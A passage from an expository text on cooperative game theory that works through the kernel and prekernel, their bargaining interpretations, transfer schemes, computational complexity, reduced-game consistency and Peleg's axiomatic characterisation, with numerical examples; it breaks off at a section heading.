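If player 3's payoff in game A is fixed at 1, players 1 and 2 share 5. In the core, player 1 can get at most 4 and player 2 at most 3, so player 1's range is 2 to 4. The kernel gives him 3, the midpoint. The kernel also picks the midpoint for the other two pairs. With player 2's payoff fixed at 2, player 3's range against player 1 is 0 to 2, and he gets 1. With player 1's payoff fixed at 3, player 2's range against player 3 is 1 to 3, and he gets 2. The division (4, 1, 1) instead puts player 1 at the top of his range against player 2.

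A payoff in the middle of a player's range stays in the middle when the units change. If we record player 1's payoff in half-units, his range becomes 4 to 8 and his payoff becomes 6, which is still the midpoint. The ends of the range come from the core, which involves no comparison between players. Iñarra and colleagues conclude that the objection about utility is "not entirely valid", at least for kernel payoffs in the core.

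The negative surpluses also make more sense on this reading, because they measure how much more one player could demand from another. Player 1 could ask player 2 for up to 1 more unit before players 2 and 3 had any reason to leave together, and player 2 could ask the same of player 1 before players 1 and 3 did. The coalitions 13 and 23 limit these demands even though nobody carries out a threat.

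The midpoint argument sometimes cannot tell us which core payoff to choose. In the glove market, the core is also the kernel. If any player gives another a small amount at a core payoff, some pair with a left and a right glove ends up with less than 1, so the division is no longer in the core. Every range of possible transfers therefore has length zero, and every core payoff bisects all of them, including the payoff at which the right-glove owners get nothing.

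The property also needs a payoff in the core, and game B's core is empty. We can get around this by imposing the same penalty p on every coalition that leaves. If we fix player 3's payoff at 24 in game B, the pairs 13 and 23 have no reason to leave as long as player 1 gets at least 6 − p and player 2 gets at least 16 − p. Players 1 and 2 share 18, so player 1's range is from 6 − p to 2 + p. Its midpoint is 4, his kernel payoff, for every penalty of 2 or more. But this works only because the penalty is the same for every coalition. If the penalty is 5 for 13 and 9 for 23, player 1's range is 1 to 11 and the midpoint is 6.

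### Splitting what the outside options leave

Serrano (1997), in *Reinterpreting the kernel*, interprets the kernel without using the core or penalties. The paper rewrites the kernel's equations as a bargaining problem between two players whose partners' payoffs are fixed. This bargaining problem is the pair's reduced game.

Let d_k be the most that k could keep for himself without l, if he pays his other partners what they get at x. This is his outside option, and his surplus against l is d_k − x_k. The prekernel equation s_kl = s_lk then becomes d_k − x_k = d_l − x_l, which we can solve for x_k:

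x_k = d_k + ½ (x_k + x_l − d_k − d_l).

So each player in a pair gets his outside option plus half of what remains of their shared amount after both outside options are subtracted. In game A, players 1 and 2 share 5. Without player 2, player 1 can earn 3 with player 3 and pay him 1, so his outside option is 2. Player 2's is 2 − 1 = 1. That leaves 2, which they split equally, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. The table shows the same calculation for every pair in both games.

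| Game and pair | Amount shared | Outside options | Left over | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 and 2 | 5 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| A: 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| A: 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| B: 1 and 2 | 18 | 6 and 16 | −4 | 4 and 14 |
| B: 1 and 3 | 28 | 6 and 26 | −4 | 4 and 24 |
| B: 2 and 3 | 38 | 16 and 26 | −4 | 14 and 24 |

The formula also puts each player halfway between his own outside option and what he would get if the other player received only hers. For player 1 against player 2 in game A, these amounts are 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, the same range as before. Each player's position is therefore defined by his own payoffs alone.

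Serrano and Shimomura connect this to the best-known theory of two-person bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each gets if they fail to agree. For players 1 and 2 in game A, this product is (3 − 2) × (2 − 1) = 1 at the kernel payoff. It is smaller at any other division of the 5 units, such as (3.5, 1.5), where it is 0.75. If we double the numbers on one player's scale, every product doubles and the best division stays the same. The prekernel consists of the payoffs at which every pair follows Nash's rule, with the outside options as the point of disagreement, though many people had thought it far removed from his theory.

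Game B is harder to fit to this reading. The outside options of players 1 and 2 add up to 22, but the two share only 18, so they have to split a shortfall of 4 instead of a gain. Both options depend on hiring player 3, so they cannot both be available, and a player who believed his own was available would leave. Nash's product is then a product of two losses, which nobody has a reason to maximise. Serrano and Shimomura accept that in such cases the grand coalition must stay together for some other reason, as may happen when people share the cost of a project with decreasing returns. They do not regard this as a defect, because the solution adapts easily to players who split into several groups, but we still need to know which groups will form.

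### Why equal shares, and why these outside options?

Serrano's rewriting deals with the objection about utility. The equations describe equal splits of money and imply nothing about whether the two players are equally happy. A rich player and a poor player who split 2 units get 1 each, however much a unit is worth to either player.

It does not follow that the split should be equal. Suppose player 1 always took three quarters of what the outside options leave when he bargained with player 2. With player 3's payoff at 1, he would get 3.5 and player 2 would get 1.5. This rule is just as independent of units as the kernel, because changing the scale does not change which point is three quarters of the way along a range. Iñarra and colleagues report that Gooni Orshan and Peter Sudhölter have studied kernels with unequal splits of this kind. The case for equal shares is that, once we have allowed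 for the two players' outside options, the worths of the coalitions give no reason to favour either player. But real bargainers also differ in patience, skill and need, which the model leaves out. The core avoids the issue. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, points out that the core has nothing to do with fairness, whereas some other solutions rest on an axiom of symmetry. The kernel's equal split is an assumption of that sort.

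The outside options are also open to question, because they depend on the payoffs they are supposed to explain. Player 1's option against player 3 is to work with player 2 at player 2's current payoff of 2. But if players 1 and 3 failed to agree, both would want to work with player 2, who could ask for more. If he asked for 3, player 1's outside option would fall from 2 to 4 − 3 = 1, and player 3's would stay at 0, since he would do better alone than with player 2. Splitting the remaining 3 units equally would then give player 1 a payoff of 2.5 and player 3 a payoff of 1.5, instead of 3 and 1. The kernel assumes that everyone else's payoff stays fixed while two players bargain, and it assumes this for all pairs at once.

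Even if we keep the kernel's outside options, a player might reasonably ignore one that he would never use. On this view, two players should split everything they share equally, unless one of them would then get less than his outside option. In game A, the equal split (2, 2, 2) satisfies this rule for every pair. Players 1 and 3, for example, share 4, and their outside options are 2 and 0, so neither does better without the other. The rule compares no utilities, but it doesn't select the kernel's division, (3, 2, 1). To prefer that division, we need an argument that an outside option should raise a player's payoff even when he would be worse off taking it.

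Serrano (1997) argues for the prekernel with a bargaining procedure that leads to it. Another approach is to look for general principles that single out these equations. In *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, Bhattacharya (2022) gives new characterisations of the core and then compares it with solutions like the kernel. He writes that the core has an immediate intuitive explanation, while solutions like the kernel seem less straightforward, and whether we accept them depends more strongly on axioms.

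## Does bargaining between pairs of players lead to the kernel?

The kernel would be easier to accept if self-interested players reached payoffs in it. Some models let pairs of players correct their payoffs by a fixed rule, while others let each player bargain for as much as he can get.

### Paying half the difference

At a conference in Jerusalem in 1965, Maschler proposed a procedure for approaching the kernel. When two players' surpluses against each other differ, the player with the smaller surplus pays half the difference to the other. This makes the two surpluses equal, as it did for players 1 and 3 in game B. Another pair then does the same, which usually makes the first pair's surpluses unequal again.

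The table follows the procedure in game A, starting from the equal split. Its last column lists the largest difference between any two players' surpluses against each other.

| Payment | Payoffs afterwards | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2, 2) | 2 |
| 2 pays 1 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5, 2) | 1.5 |
| 3 pays 1 0.75 | (3.25, 1.5, 1.25) | 0.75 |
| 1 pays 2 0.375 | (2.875, 1.875, 1.25) | 0.375 |
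| 3 pays 1 0.1875 | (3.0625, 1.875, 1.0625) | 0.1875 |
| 1 pays 2 0.09375 | (2.96875, 1.96875, 1.0625) | 0.09375 |

From here on each payment is half the previous one, and the payoffs approach the kernel's (3, 2, 1) without ever reaching it. The order of the pairs matters. If players 1 and 3, who start out furthest apart, had bargained first, player 3 would have paid 1 unit and the process would have ended there.

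Maschler left open whether his procedure converges, and Stearns (1968) solved the problem in *Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games*. The payoffs converge to a point in the kernel even if players pay less than half the difference and the pairs take turns in any order, as long as infinitely many of the payments are maximal, meaning that no pair could have made a larger one at that moment. Without this condition, players 1 and 2 could settle their difference and never let player 3 have a turn. Since the kernel is a set of imputations, no payment may leave the payer with less than he could earn alone. Meinhardt reports that Ulrich Faigle, Walter Kern and Jeroen Kuipers extended the theorem to the prekernel, which has no such limit. He finds a logical flaw in their proof but accepts the result.

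Where the process ends can depend on where it starts. In the glove market, (0, 0, 1, 1) is in the kernel, so if the left-glove owners begin with nothing, no pair has a difference to settle and they keep nothing. Kalai, Maschler and Owen (1975), in *Asymptotic stability and other properties of trajectories and transfer sequences*, proved that the ordered list of excesses, which defines the nucleolus, improves throughout the process. But the process can stop short of the nucleolus, because each payment changes only two payoffs, and moving from (0, 0, 1, 1) to the nucleolus, where everyone gets ½, requires all four to change together.

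They also found that only the nucleolus can attract the process from every nearby starting point, and that it does so exactly when it is an isolated point of the set to which the payments lead. In a convex game, where the kernel consists of the nucleolus alone, the nucleolus is always isolated. In the glove market, it lies in the middle of a segment of that set, and the process never reverses a small move along the segment.

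### How hard the kernel is to compute

To make these payments, the players need to know their surpluses. With n players, 2^(n−2) coalitions contain k but not l, so each surplus is a maximum over that many excesses. With 20 players, there are 262,144 such coalitions for each member of a pair, and there are 190 pairs. The lecture notes *The Kernel* estimate that one payment requires on the order of n·2^n operations.

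Since the payments can shrink forever, a practical version stops when the largest difference is at most some fraction ε of v(N). According to the same notes, if the pair with the largest difference always goes next, this takes at most

n log₂(δ₀ / (ε v(N)))

payments, where δ₀ is the largest difference at the start. In game A, with ε = 5%, we can stop once the largest difference is 0.3 or less. From (2.5, 1.5, 2), where it is 1.5, the bound is about 7 payments, and the table shows that 3 are enough. A faster version considers only coalitions whose size lies between two fixed limits. The number of coalitions then grows only polynomially with n, but the result may be wrong if a player's best coalition is larger or smaller than the limits allow.

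A game with n players whose worths follow no pattern takes about 2^n numbers to write down, so its kernel is hard to compute partly because the game itself is so large. The difficulty is more interesting for games with a short description, such as graph games. In a graph game, every pair of players has a weight, which may be negative, and a coalition earns the sum of the weights of the pairs inside it. A game with twenty players then takes only 190 numbers to describe. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied these games because they thought a solution for realistic players should not require unlimited computation. They conjectured that checking whether a payoff vector is in the kernel is NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP.

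In *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) proved the conjecture and showed that the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions in NP. They start with a satisfiable logical formula and write each satisfying assignment as a binary string. Deciding whether the largest string ends in 1 was already known to be complete for Δ₂ᴾ. They then build a graph game with two special players, c and s, and consider the imputation that gives 1 to s and nothing to anyone else.

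- The surplus of c against s is a constant plus a number that encodes the largest string.
- The surplus of s against c is the same amount, plus 1 if the last digit is 1, minus the 1 that s already receives.

The kernel condition for c and s therefore holds exactly when the last digit is 1, and every other pair always satisfies it. So any method for testing membership in the kernel could also be used to answer the question about the formula.

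For comparison, checking membership in the core of a graph game is complete for co-NP, a class inside Δ₂ᴾ, and checking membership in the bargaining set is complete for a class that contains Δ₂ᴾ. This agrees with Maschler and Peleg's experience that the kernel is easier to handle than the bargaining set. Greco and colleagues show that checking membership in the kernel takes polynomial time on graphs of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees, if the weights are not too large.

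We can nevertheless easily find one prekernel payoff in a graph game by splitting the weight of every pair equally between its two members. The excess of a coalition is then minus half the total weight of the pairs that have one member inside it and one outside. Its complement has the same excess, because the same pairs are split between the two. If a coalition contains k and not l, its complement contains l and not k, so s_kl = s_lk. Deng and Papadimitriou showed that this payoff vector is both the Shapley value and the prenucleolus. So the players in a graph game can find a balanced division quickly, but they may be unable to tell whether a different proposed division is balanced.

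There are also methods for general games. In *On the computation of the nucleolus of a cooperative game* (2001), Faigle, Kern and Kuipers combine Maschler's payments with a method from linear programming. If we can quickly find the largest excess at any payoff vector, their algorithm quickly finds a payoff in both the prekernel and the least core (the set of preimputations that minimize the largest excess). Their *Computing an element in the lexicographic kernel of a game* (2006) improves on this with an algorithm that needs only the surpluses.

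Meinhardt's own method avoids the endless small payments. If we know which coalitions determine the surpluses, the prekernel conditions are linear equations. At the equal split in game A, two-player coalitions attain all the surpluses, and setting their excesses equal gives

x1 − x2 = 1, x1 − x3 = 2, x2 − x3 = 1, x1 + x2 + x3 = 6.

The only solution is (3, 2, 1). In general the solution may change which coalitions matter, so the method finds the new coalitions and solves again. Meinhardt proves that it needs at most n(n−1)/2 − 1 rounds and reports that n + 1 are usually enough. Each round still requires computing all the surpluses.

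### A reason to pay

Stearns's scheme gives a player, such as player 1 at (4, 1, 1) in game A, no reason to pay. Other adjustment rules also lead to other solutions. Grotte's *Dynamics of Cooperative Games* recounts how Louis Billera turned Stearns's payments into a continuous flow that also leads to the kernel. It then constructs flows that lead to the core, to the Shapley value and, under certain conditions, to the nucleolus. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence for the kernel.

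Serrano (1997) replaces the fixed rule with bargaining between self-interested players. Each period begins with a status quo, which is a division of v(N). Serrano and Shimomura (2001), in *A Comparison of the Average Prekernel and the Prekernel*, set out the rules for a variant of the model in which a player does not know in advance whom he will face. With a known pair, the rules are:

1. Chance picks two players, who may bargain over the amount they share at the status quo. Everyone else's payoff stays fixed.
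2. Chance picks one of the two, with equal probability, to propose a new division of this amount.
3. If the other player accepts, the proposal becomes the status quo for the next period.
4. If he rejects it, the old status quo survives with probability ρ. With probability 1 − ρ, he hires his best coalition without the proposer and receives his outside option, and the proposer gets the rest of what the two shared.

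In equilibrium, the status quo never changes, and in every round of bargaining the two players use strategies that form a stationary subgame perfect equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be a best reply at every point, including points that play never reaches. Stationarity requires each player to act the same way whenever he faces the same situation.

Suppose that k proposes to l. If l rejects, he can expect (1 − ρ)d_l + ρx_l, where d_l is his outside option, so k offers him exactly that and keeps the rest. When l proposes, he does the same to k. Averaging over the two cases, k's expected gain from a round of bargaining is

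½ (1 − ρ)(s_kl − s_lk).

This is Stearns's payment multiplied by 1 − ρ. The status quo persists only if no player expects to gain by bargaining with another, so the two surpluses must be equal for every pair, which is the definition of the prekernel. Serrano's result covers monotonic TU games, in which a coalition's worth never falls when it admits more members, and there the equation holds for every ρ below 1. In games without transferable utility, the divisions open to a pair can lie on a curve, and the result holds only in the limit as ρ approaches 1, when a rejection almost never triggers the outside coalition.

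At (4, 1, 1) in game A, with ρ = 0.9, player 1's outside option against player 2 is to work with player 3 and keep 2. If player 1 rejects an offer, he can expect 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, so player 2 offers him 3.8 and keeps 1.2. Player 1 cannot gain in the same way, because player 2's outside option is 1, which player 2 already gets. Player 2 therefore expects to gain 0.1 from a round of bargaining, so (4, 1, 1) is not an equilibrium.

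Player 1 gives way because a refusal might leave him with 2, so an outside option can affect a player's payoff even when he would be worse off taking it. But this happens only because player 1 cannot turn down the outside coalition. If he could, he would keep 4 after every refusal, and player 2 could not win any concession from him. At any core payoff, no player's outside option is worth more than what he has, so every core payoff would be an equilibrium if players were free to turn down their outside options. The kernel emerges only if a refusal sometimes causes a break that the player who refused does not want. This is a specific assumption about how negotiations fail, though not an absurd one, since they do sometimes collapse by accident.

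The rule that the proposer gets the rest after a break is also important when the core is empty. At (4, 14, 24) in game B, players 1 and 2 share 18 and have outside options of 6 and 16. If player 1 also received his outside option after a break, he would get 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 on average by provoking a rejection, but only 3.8 by making an acceptable offer. Under Serrano's rule he gets only 18 − 16 = 2 after a break, so provoking a rejection gains him nothing. This still assumes that the players stay together.

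### Players who do not look ahead

In this calculation, players consider only the current round. Serrano and Shimomura say we should assume either that the players care only about present payoffs, or that each "player" is a large population, such as a social class, which sends a different representative each time.

Without such an assumption, the players would have to consider how each agreement affects later bargaining. In the table for game A, player 1 first takes 0.5 from player 2. This lowers player 2's payoff, so player 1's outside option against player 3 rises from 2 to 2.5. If player 1 looked ahead, this increase would be part of the value of bargaining with player 2, and player 3 would have a reason to prevent the deal. The formula for the expected gain leaves out these effects.

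The population interpretation makes short-sightedness reasonable, because a representative who bargains only once has no future rounds to consider. But it turns the status quo into something like the customary pay of workers, managers and owners, which many separate bargains hold in place. This fits a labour market better than it fits three particular people dividing 6 units, and the kernel was designed for groups of particular people.

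Serrano's model shows which divisions would last, but not that bargaining from another starting point would reach one of them. Stearns proves convergence, but for payments that nobody has a reason to make. His theorem does not apply directly to Serrano's model. The expected movement there has the same direction as Stearns's payments, but actual offers vary around that direction depending on who proposes.

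Iñarra and colleagues describe a later model by Chih Chang and Cheng-Cheng Hu (2017) that is close to Serrano's. In both, chance picks pairs of players, who bargain over what they share, and their outside options come from the pair's reduced game. Sharon Rochford studied assignment games in 1984, in which, for example, each seller trades with one buyer. She showed that if every matched pair splits its gains equally after allowing for what each partner could get elsewhere, the outcome is in the kernel. The outside options in such a market are real alternative partners, which makes bargaining in pairs more natural than in a general game.

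Bargaining between pairs cannot choose among several kernel payoffs, since by definition no pair has anything left to settle at any of them. Iñarra and colleagues report that in 1993 Serrano also found a procedure that leads to the nucleolus in superadditive games with three players, and showed that the result extends to larger groups only if we restrict the games, for example to bankruptcy problems.

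## What does it mean for a solution to be consistent?

In Serrano's model, each pair of players bargains within its reduced game. Davis and Maschler defined a reduced game for every subgroup of players. Comparing a game with its reduced games gives an argument for the prekernel that does not rely on a model of how people bargain.

### The game left to a subgroup

Take a game v, a payoff vector x and a subgroup T of the players. Suppose that everyone outside T accepts his payoff in x and is willing to work for it with anyone in T. The Davis–Maschler reduced game on T has the worths

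v_T(T) = v(N) − x(N \ T),

v_T(S) = max {v(S ∪ Q) − x(Q) : Q ⊆ N \ T} for every smaller coalition S in T,

where N \ T is the set of players outside T, and the empty set again has worth 0. In words, T as a whole keeps what is left of v(N) after the outsiders have received their payoffs. A smaller coalition may hire any outsiders it likes, or none, and keeps what remains after paying them.

For players 2 and 3 in game A at (3, 2, 1), player 1 is the only outsider and costs 3.

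- Together, players 2 and 3 have 6 − 3 = 3.
- Player 2 can earn 0 alone or 4 − 3 = 1 with player 1, so his worth is 1.
- Player 3 can earn 0 alone or 3 − 3 = 0 with player 1, so his worth is 0.

These two worths are the players' outside options, so an equal split of the remaining 2 units gives them 2 and 1 again.

The definition assumes that the grand coalition stays together, so the whole subgroup, unlike its parts, cannot choose which outsiders to work with. In game C, players 1 and 2 can earn 10 by themselves, but at (1, 1, 0) their reduced game gives the pair only 2 − 0 = 2.

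Several players in a larger subgroup may count on the same outsider. Suppose that everyone in the glove market gets ½ and we remove player 4, who owns a right glove. Players 1 and 2, who own left gloves, can each hire him for ½, earn 1 and keep ½. Together they can still make only one pair with his glove, so their joint worth is ½, less than the sum of their separate worths. The reduced game is therefore not superadditive, although the original game is.

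### A ruling that survives an appeal

A solution is consistent if, whenever it assigns x to a game, it also assigns each subgroup's part of x to that subgroup's reduced game. Serrano and Shimomura compare a solution to a court. Suppose the court divides something among three parties, and the third is satisfied but the other two appeal. A consistent court, taking the third party's award as given, confirms the other two awards. If coalitions have power, those who appeal may also use the resources of the satisfied parties, as long as they give them what the court awarded.

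Thomson (2011), in *Consistency and its converse*, also interprets consistency in terms of fairness. When some players leave with their payoffs, the others are not responsible for the change, so none of them should gain while another loses. The total left for them is the same as before, so each of their payoffs must stay the same.

The Talmud's bankruptcy case shows how consistency can extend a rule for two people to a larger group. Iñarra and colleagues recall the Talmud's rule for two people who dispute a garment. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the second concedes half to the first, and they split the contested half equally. In the division (50, 75, 75), creditors 1 and 2 share 125 and claim 100 and 200. Creditor 1 concedes 25, creditor 2 concedes nothing, and they split the other 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. Creditors 2 and 3 both claim all of the 150 they share,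 so each gets 75.

No other division of the estate passes this test for every pair. Suppose two different divisions x and y both pass. Since they have the same total, some creditor i gets more in x than in y, and some creditor j gets less. We can assume that i and j together get at least as much in x as in y, since otherwise we can swap x with y and i with j. The garment rule never gives anyone less when there is more to share, so j cannot get less in x, which is a contradiction. The same concessions appear in the Davis–Maschler reduced game, where creditor 2 can pay creditor 3 his 75 and keep 25 of the 100 they can secure together, while creditor 1 can secure nothing.

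The Shapley value fails the test. In game A it is (2.5, 2, 1.5), so players 1 and 2 share 4.5. Player 1 can keep 1.5 by hiring player 3 for 1.5, and player 2 can keep 0.5 the same way. Applied to these two players, the Shapley value gives each of them that amount plus half of the remaining 2.5, so they get 2.75 and 1.75 instead of 2.5 and 2.

If a solution allows several payoffs, consistency requires only that a subgroup's original payoffs remain acceptable in its reduced game. Other payoffs may be acceptable there too, and switching to one of them could produce a division that the solution does not allow in the whole game. Orshan and Sudhölter (2003), in *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus*, study a property that excludes this by requiring every such switch to produce a division that the solution allows in the whole game. They prove that, with an infinite supply of potential players, only the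 prenucleolus combines this property with three basic axioms that the prekernel also satisfies. The prekernel therefore lacks the property.

### Checking a proposal pair by pair

Converse consistency requires that if a solution assigns the restriction of a preimputation x to the reduced game of every pair of players, it also assigns x to the whole game. As Serrano and Shimomura put it, an arbitrator who wants to know whether a proposal is acceptable then only has to check every pair.

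Thomson finds this property less compelling as a principle than consistency, but useful for computation, because two-player problems are usually easier. He also points out that it helps us check a proposal but not find one. It does suggest a search, in which we visit the pairs in turn and correct each according to the two-player rule. Maschler's payments work this way.

The prenucleolus is consistent but not conversely consistent. In the glove market, every pair is in balance at (0, 0, 1, 1). The prenucleolus of a two-player game is the balanced division, so this payoff vector passes every pairwise check. But the prenucleolus of the whole game gives each player ½.

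A rule can also be conversely consistent without being consistent. One example is a rule that balances two players in the usual way and accepts every preimputation in larger games. It is conversely consistent because it never rejects a preimputation that passes the pairwise checks. However, it accepts (6, 0, 0) in game A, where players 1 and 2 would split their 6 units as 3.5 and 2.5 if they applied the rule to their reduced game, so it is not consistent.

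Consistency keeps a solution from including too many payoff vectors in large games, and converse consistency keeps it from including too few. An efficient solution with both properties contains exactly those preimputations for which the payoffs to each pair of players belong to the solution of that pair's reduced game. The solution for two-player games therefore determines the solution for any number of players. Peleg (1986) used this in *On the reduced game property and its converse* to characterise the prekernel.

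### Why the prekernel and the core have both properties

Both properties of the prekernel follow from the fact that a player's surplus against another is the same in the reduced game as in the original game. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) describes this fact as straightforward to verify.

Let T contain players k and l. A coalition R that contains k and not l consists of some members S of T and some outsiders Q. We can find the largest excess among all such coalitions in two stages. For each S, we first find the best outsiders to add, and then we choose the best S:

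s_kl(x) = max over S of [ max over Q of (v(S ∪ Q) − x(Q)) − x(S) ].

Since S contains k but not l, it is neither empty nor all of T. The second formula in the definition of the reduced game therefore applies, and the inner maximum is v_T(S). The right-hand side is then the largest value of v_T(S) − x(S), which is the surplus of k against l in the reduced game.

For example, the table shows player 1's surplus against player 3 in the glove market when everyone gets ½ and player 4 is the outsider.

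| Members of T in the coalition | Excess without player 4 | Excess with player 4 | Excess in the reduced game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

The surplus is 0, whether we take the largest of the four excesses in the original game or the larger of the two in the reduced game.

Now suppose x is in the prekernel of the original game. The members of T receive v(N) − x(N \ T) in total, which is v_T(T), so the restriction of x to T is a preimputation of the reduced game. Any two players in T have equal surpluses against each other in the original game, and therefore in the reduced game. So the restriction is in the prekernel of the reduced game, and the prekernel is consistent.

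Conversely, suppose x is a preimputation whose restriction to each pair of players is in the prekernel of that pair's reduced game. The two players' surpluses in each reduced game are then equal, and they are the same as s_kl(x) and s_lk(x) in the whole game. So x is in the prekernel of the whole game.

The same fact shows that the core is consistent. Every coalition other than N contains some player k and lacks some player l, so a preimputation is in the core exactly when none of its surpluses is positive. Since the surpluses don't change in the reduced games, a core payoff restricted to any subgroup is in the core of that subgroup's reduced game. Conversely, if no surplus is positive in the reduced game of any pair, none is positive in the whole game, so the preimputation is in the core.

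Any solution we can define by conditions on the surpluses of a preimputation has both properties. The intersection of the core and the prekernel is another example. The kernel is not one, because its definition also refers to v({l}), which can change in the reduced game.

### Which outsiders, and at what price?

The Davis–Maschler game assumes that outsiders work for their payoff in x, whoever hires them, and that each coalition can choose among them. We could make other assumptions. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, introduced a reduced game in which a coalition S works with all the outsiders, and everyone divides the result by the solution under study. If φ is that solution, and φ_i(R) is what it gives player i in the game among the members of R alone, the worth of S is

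v(S ∪ (N \ T)) − the sum of φ_i(S ∪ (N \ T)) over all players i outside T.

Hart (1994) explains in *The Harsanyi Value* that this definition treats the members of T who are not in S as absent. The payoffs of the players outside T can then change, because they have fewer players to work with.

In game A, the Shapley value gives player 3 a payoff of 1.5. If he works with player 2 alone, they earn 2 and the Shapley value gives him 1. In the Davis–Maschler game, player 2 must still give him 1.5 and keeps only 0.5, while in Hart and Mas-Colell's game, player 2 gives him 1 and keeps 1. Player 1 can secure 1.5 in both games. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, the individual worths of players 1 and 2 therefore add up to 2.5, out of the 4.5 they share. Splitting the remaining 2 equally gives them 2.5 and 2, which are their Shapley values in game A.

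This works in every game. Hart reports the theorem that the Shapley value is the only single-valued solution that is consistent in this sense and, in two-player games, gives each player what he could earn alone plus half of the rest. The prekernel gives the same division in two-player games. The two solutions differ because we assume different things about the outsiders.

Hervé Moulin proposed a third reduced game, in which a coalition must cooperate with all the outsiders and give them their payoffs in x. In a fourth, it cannot cooperate with any outsiders and keeps its original worth. The next table shows the result of each definition for the Talmud's estate of 200, if two players always receive their own worths and split the remainder equally.

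| What a smaller coalition may do | Division for claims of 100, 200 and 300 |
|---|---|
| Hire any outsiders at their payoffs in x (Davis and Maschler) | 50, 75, 75 |
| Work with all outsiders and apply the solution again (Hart and Mas-Colell) | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ |
| Hire all outsiders at their payoffs in x (Moulin) | 0, 100, 100 |
| Hire nobody | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ |

Under Moulin's definition, creditor 1 gets nothing. He must hire another creditor for 100, although the two earn nothing together, so his worth against the remaining creditor is −100, while that creditor's worth is 0. In the Davis–Maschler game, creditor 1 can hire nobody, so his worth is 0.

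The choice between these definitions depends on what we think people can count on once others have settled. Fixed payoffs suit outsiders who earn something like a going wage, whoever employs them. Hart and Mas-Colell's version suits partners who would divide their earnings afresh in any smaller group. It also avoids a difficulty with the kernel's outside options, which are calculated with a partner's payoff held fixed even when he could ask for more. But we can't compute its reduced game from x alone, because we also need to know the solution for smaller games.

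Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter (2020), in *Hart-Mas-Colell consistency and the core in convex games*, observe that the most appealing definition may depend on the kind of collaboration. They also report that the core of a balanced game is consistent under the first, third and fourth definitions in the table. They extend the second definition to solutions with several payoff vectors and show that the core of a convex game is then consistent for subgroups of one or two players, but they could not settle whether this holds for larger subgroups. So the case for the core depends less on the choice of reduced game than the case for the prekernel does.

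### What consistency leaves open

Consistency does not tell us how two players should split what they share. For example, the equal-division rule gives every player the same share of v(N) and ignores what smaller coalitions can earn, which the kernel takes into account. In game A it gives everyone 2. Any two players then share 4, and the rule gives them 2 each again. The same holds in every game, so the rule is consistent. It is also conversely consistent, because if every two players get the same, everyone gets the same.

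A solution with unequal shares can also be consistent. Suppose player 1 takes three quarters of what the outside options leave, as in the earlier example, but now against every other player l, while all other pairs split equally. Then s_1l = 3 s_l1 for every l. Because the surpluses are the same in the reduced games, the preimputations that satisfy these conditions form a consistent and conversely consistent solution, like the prekernel.

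Changing the reduced game doesn't remove this freedom. On convex games, Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter compare the Shapley value with the egalitarian solution of Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray, which chooses the core payoff closest to an equal split. Both satisfy Hart and Mas-Colell's condition for subgroups of one or two players, but they differ in two-player games. The Shapley value gives each player what he could earn alone and splits the rest equally, whereas the egalitarian solution splits everything equally unless one player could earn more than half alone, in which case he gets that amount.

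## Which axioms single out the prekernel?

Consistency and converse consistency extend a two-player rule to any number of players, but they do not determine the two-player rule itself. Peleg's 1986 theorem adds four axioms that do, and the prekernel is the only solution that satisfies all six.

### Peleg's theorem

In this theorem, a solution may assign to a game any set of payoff vectors that divide v(N) or less. Four of the six axioms are already familiar: non-emptiness, efficiency, consistency and converse consistency. The other two are:

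- Covariance: multiplying every worth by the same positive number multiplies the solution payoffs by that number, and a player who brings a fixed extra amount to every coalition he joins keeps that amount. If we double every worth in game A and player 1 then brings an extra 10 units, the prekernel payoff changes from (3, 2, 1) to (16, 4, 2).
- Equal treatment: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same payoff. In the glove market, the two owners of left gloves are such players.

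Driessen lists only five axioms because his definition of a solution already includes efficiency.

Peleg's theorem holds for any pool of potential players, as Orshan and Sudhölter (2011) point out in *Nonsymmetric variants of the prekernel and the prenucleolus*. This is because its proof removes players from a game but never adds any.

Peleg published a one-page correction to his paper in 1987. Driessen and other later authors state the prekernel theorem in the form given here, and its proof is short enough to check in full.

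### The proof

We already know that the prekernel is non-empty, efficient, consistent and conversely consistent. It is covariant because replacing v with αv + β and each payoff vector x with αx + β, where α > 0, multiplies every excess by α, so equal surpluses stay equal. It treats equal players equally by the same argument as for the kernel.

Now let σ be any solution that satisfies the six axioms. In a one-player game, efficiency and non-emptiness leave only the payoff v({1}).

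In a two-player game, we subtract from each coalition's worth what its members can earn alone. Both players now earn 0 alone and v(12) − v(1) − v(2) together. They contribute the same, so they get the same payoff, and by efficiency each gets half of what they earn together. Since σ is non-empty, it contains this payoff vector and no other. By covariance, we can add the individual worths back, so each player gets what he could earn alone plus half of the rest. The prekernel of the game consists of this same payoff vector.

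With three or more players, we compare σ with the prekernel in both directions:

1. Let x be in σ. Since σ is consistent, the payoffs of every pair in x belong to σ in that pair's reduced game. In two-player games σ is the prekernel, so x also passes every pairwise test of the prekernel. The prekernel is conversely consistent, so it contains x.
2. Let x be in the prekernel. Since the prekernel is consistent, x passes every pairwise test of the prekernel, and hence of σ. Since σ is conversely consistent, it contains x.

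Peleg's proof uses covariance and equal treatment only for two-player games, and non-emptiness only for games with one or two players. The theorem therefore still holds if these three axioms are required only for games of those sizes. The proof that σ is contained in the prekernel does not use the converse consistency of σ, so the other five axioms are enough for this inclusion.

### Leaving out one axiom at a time

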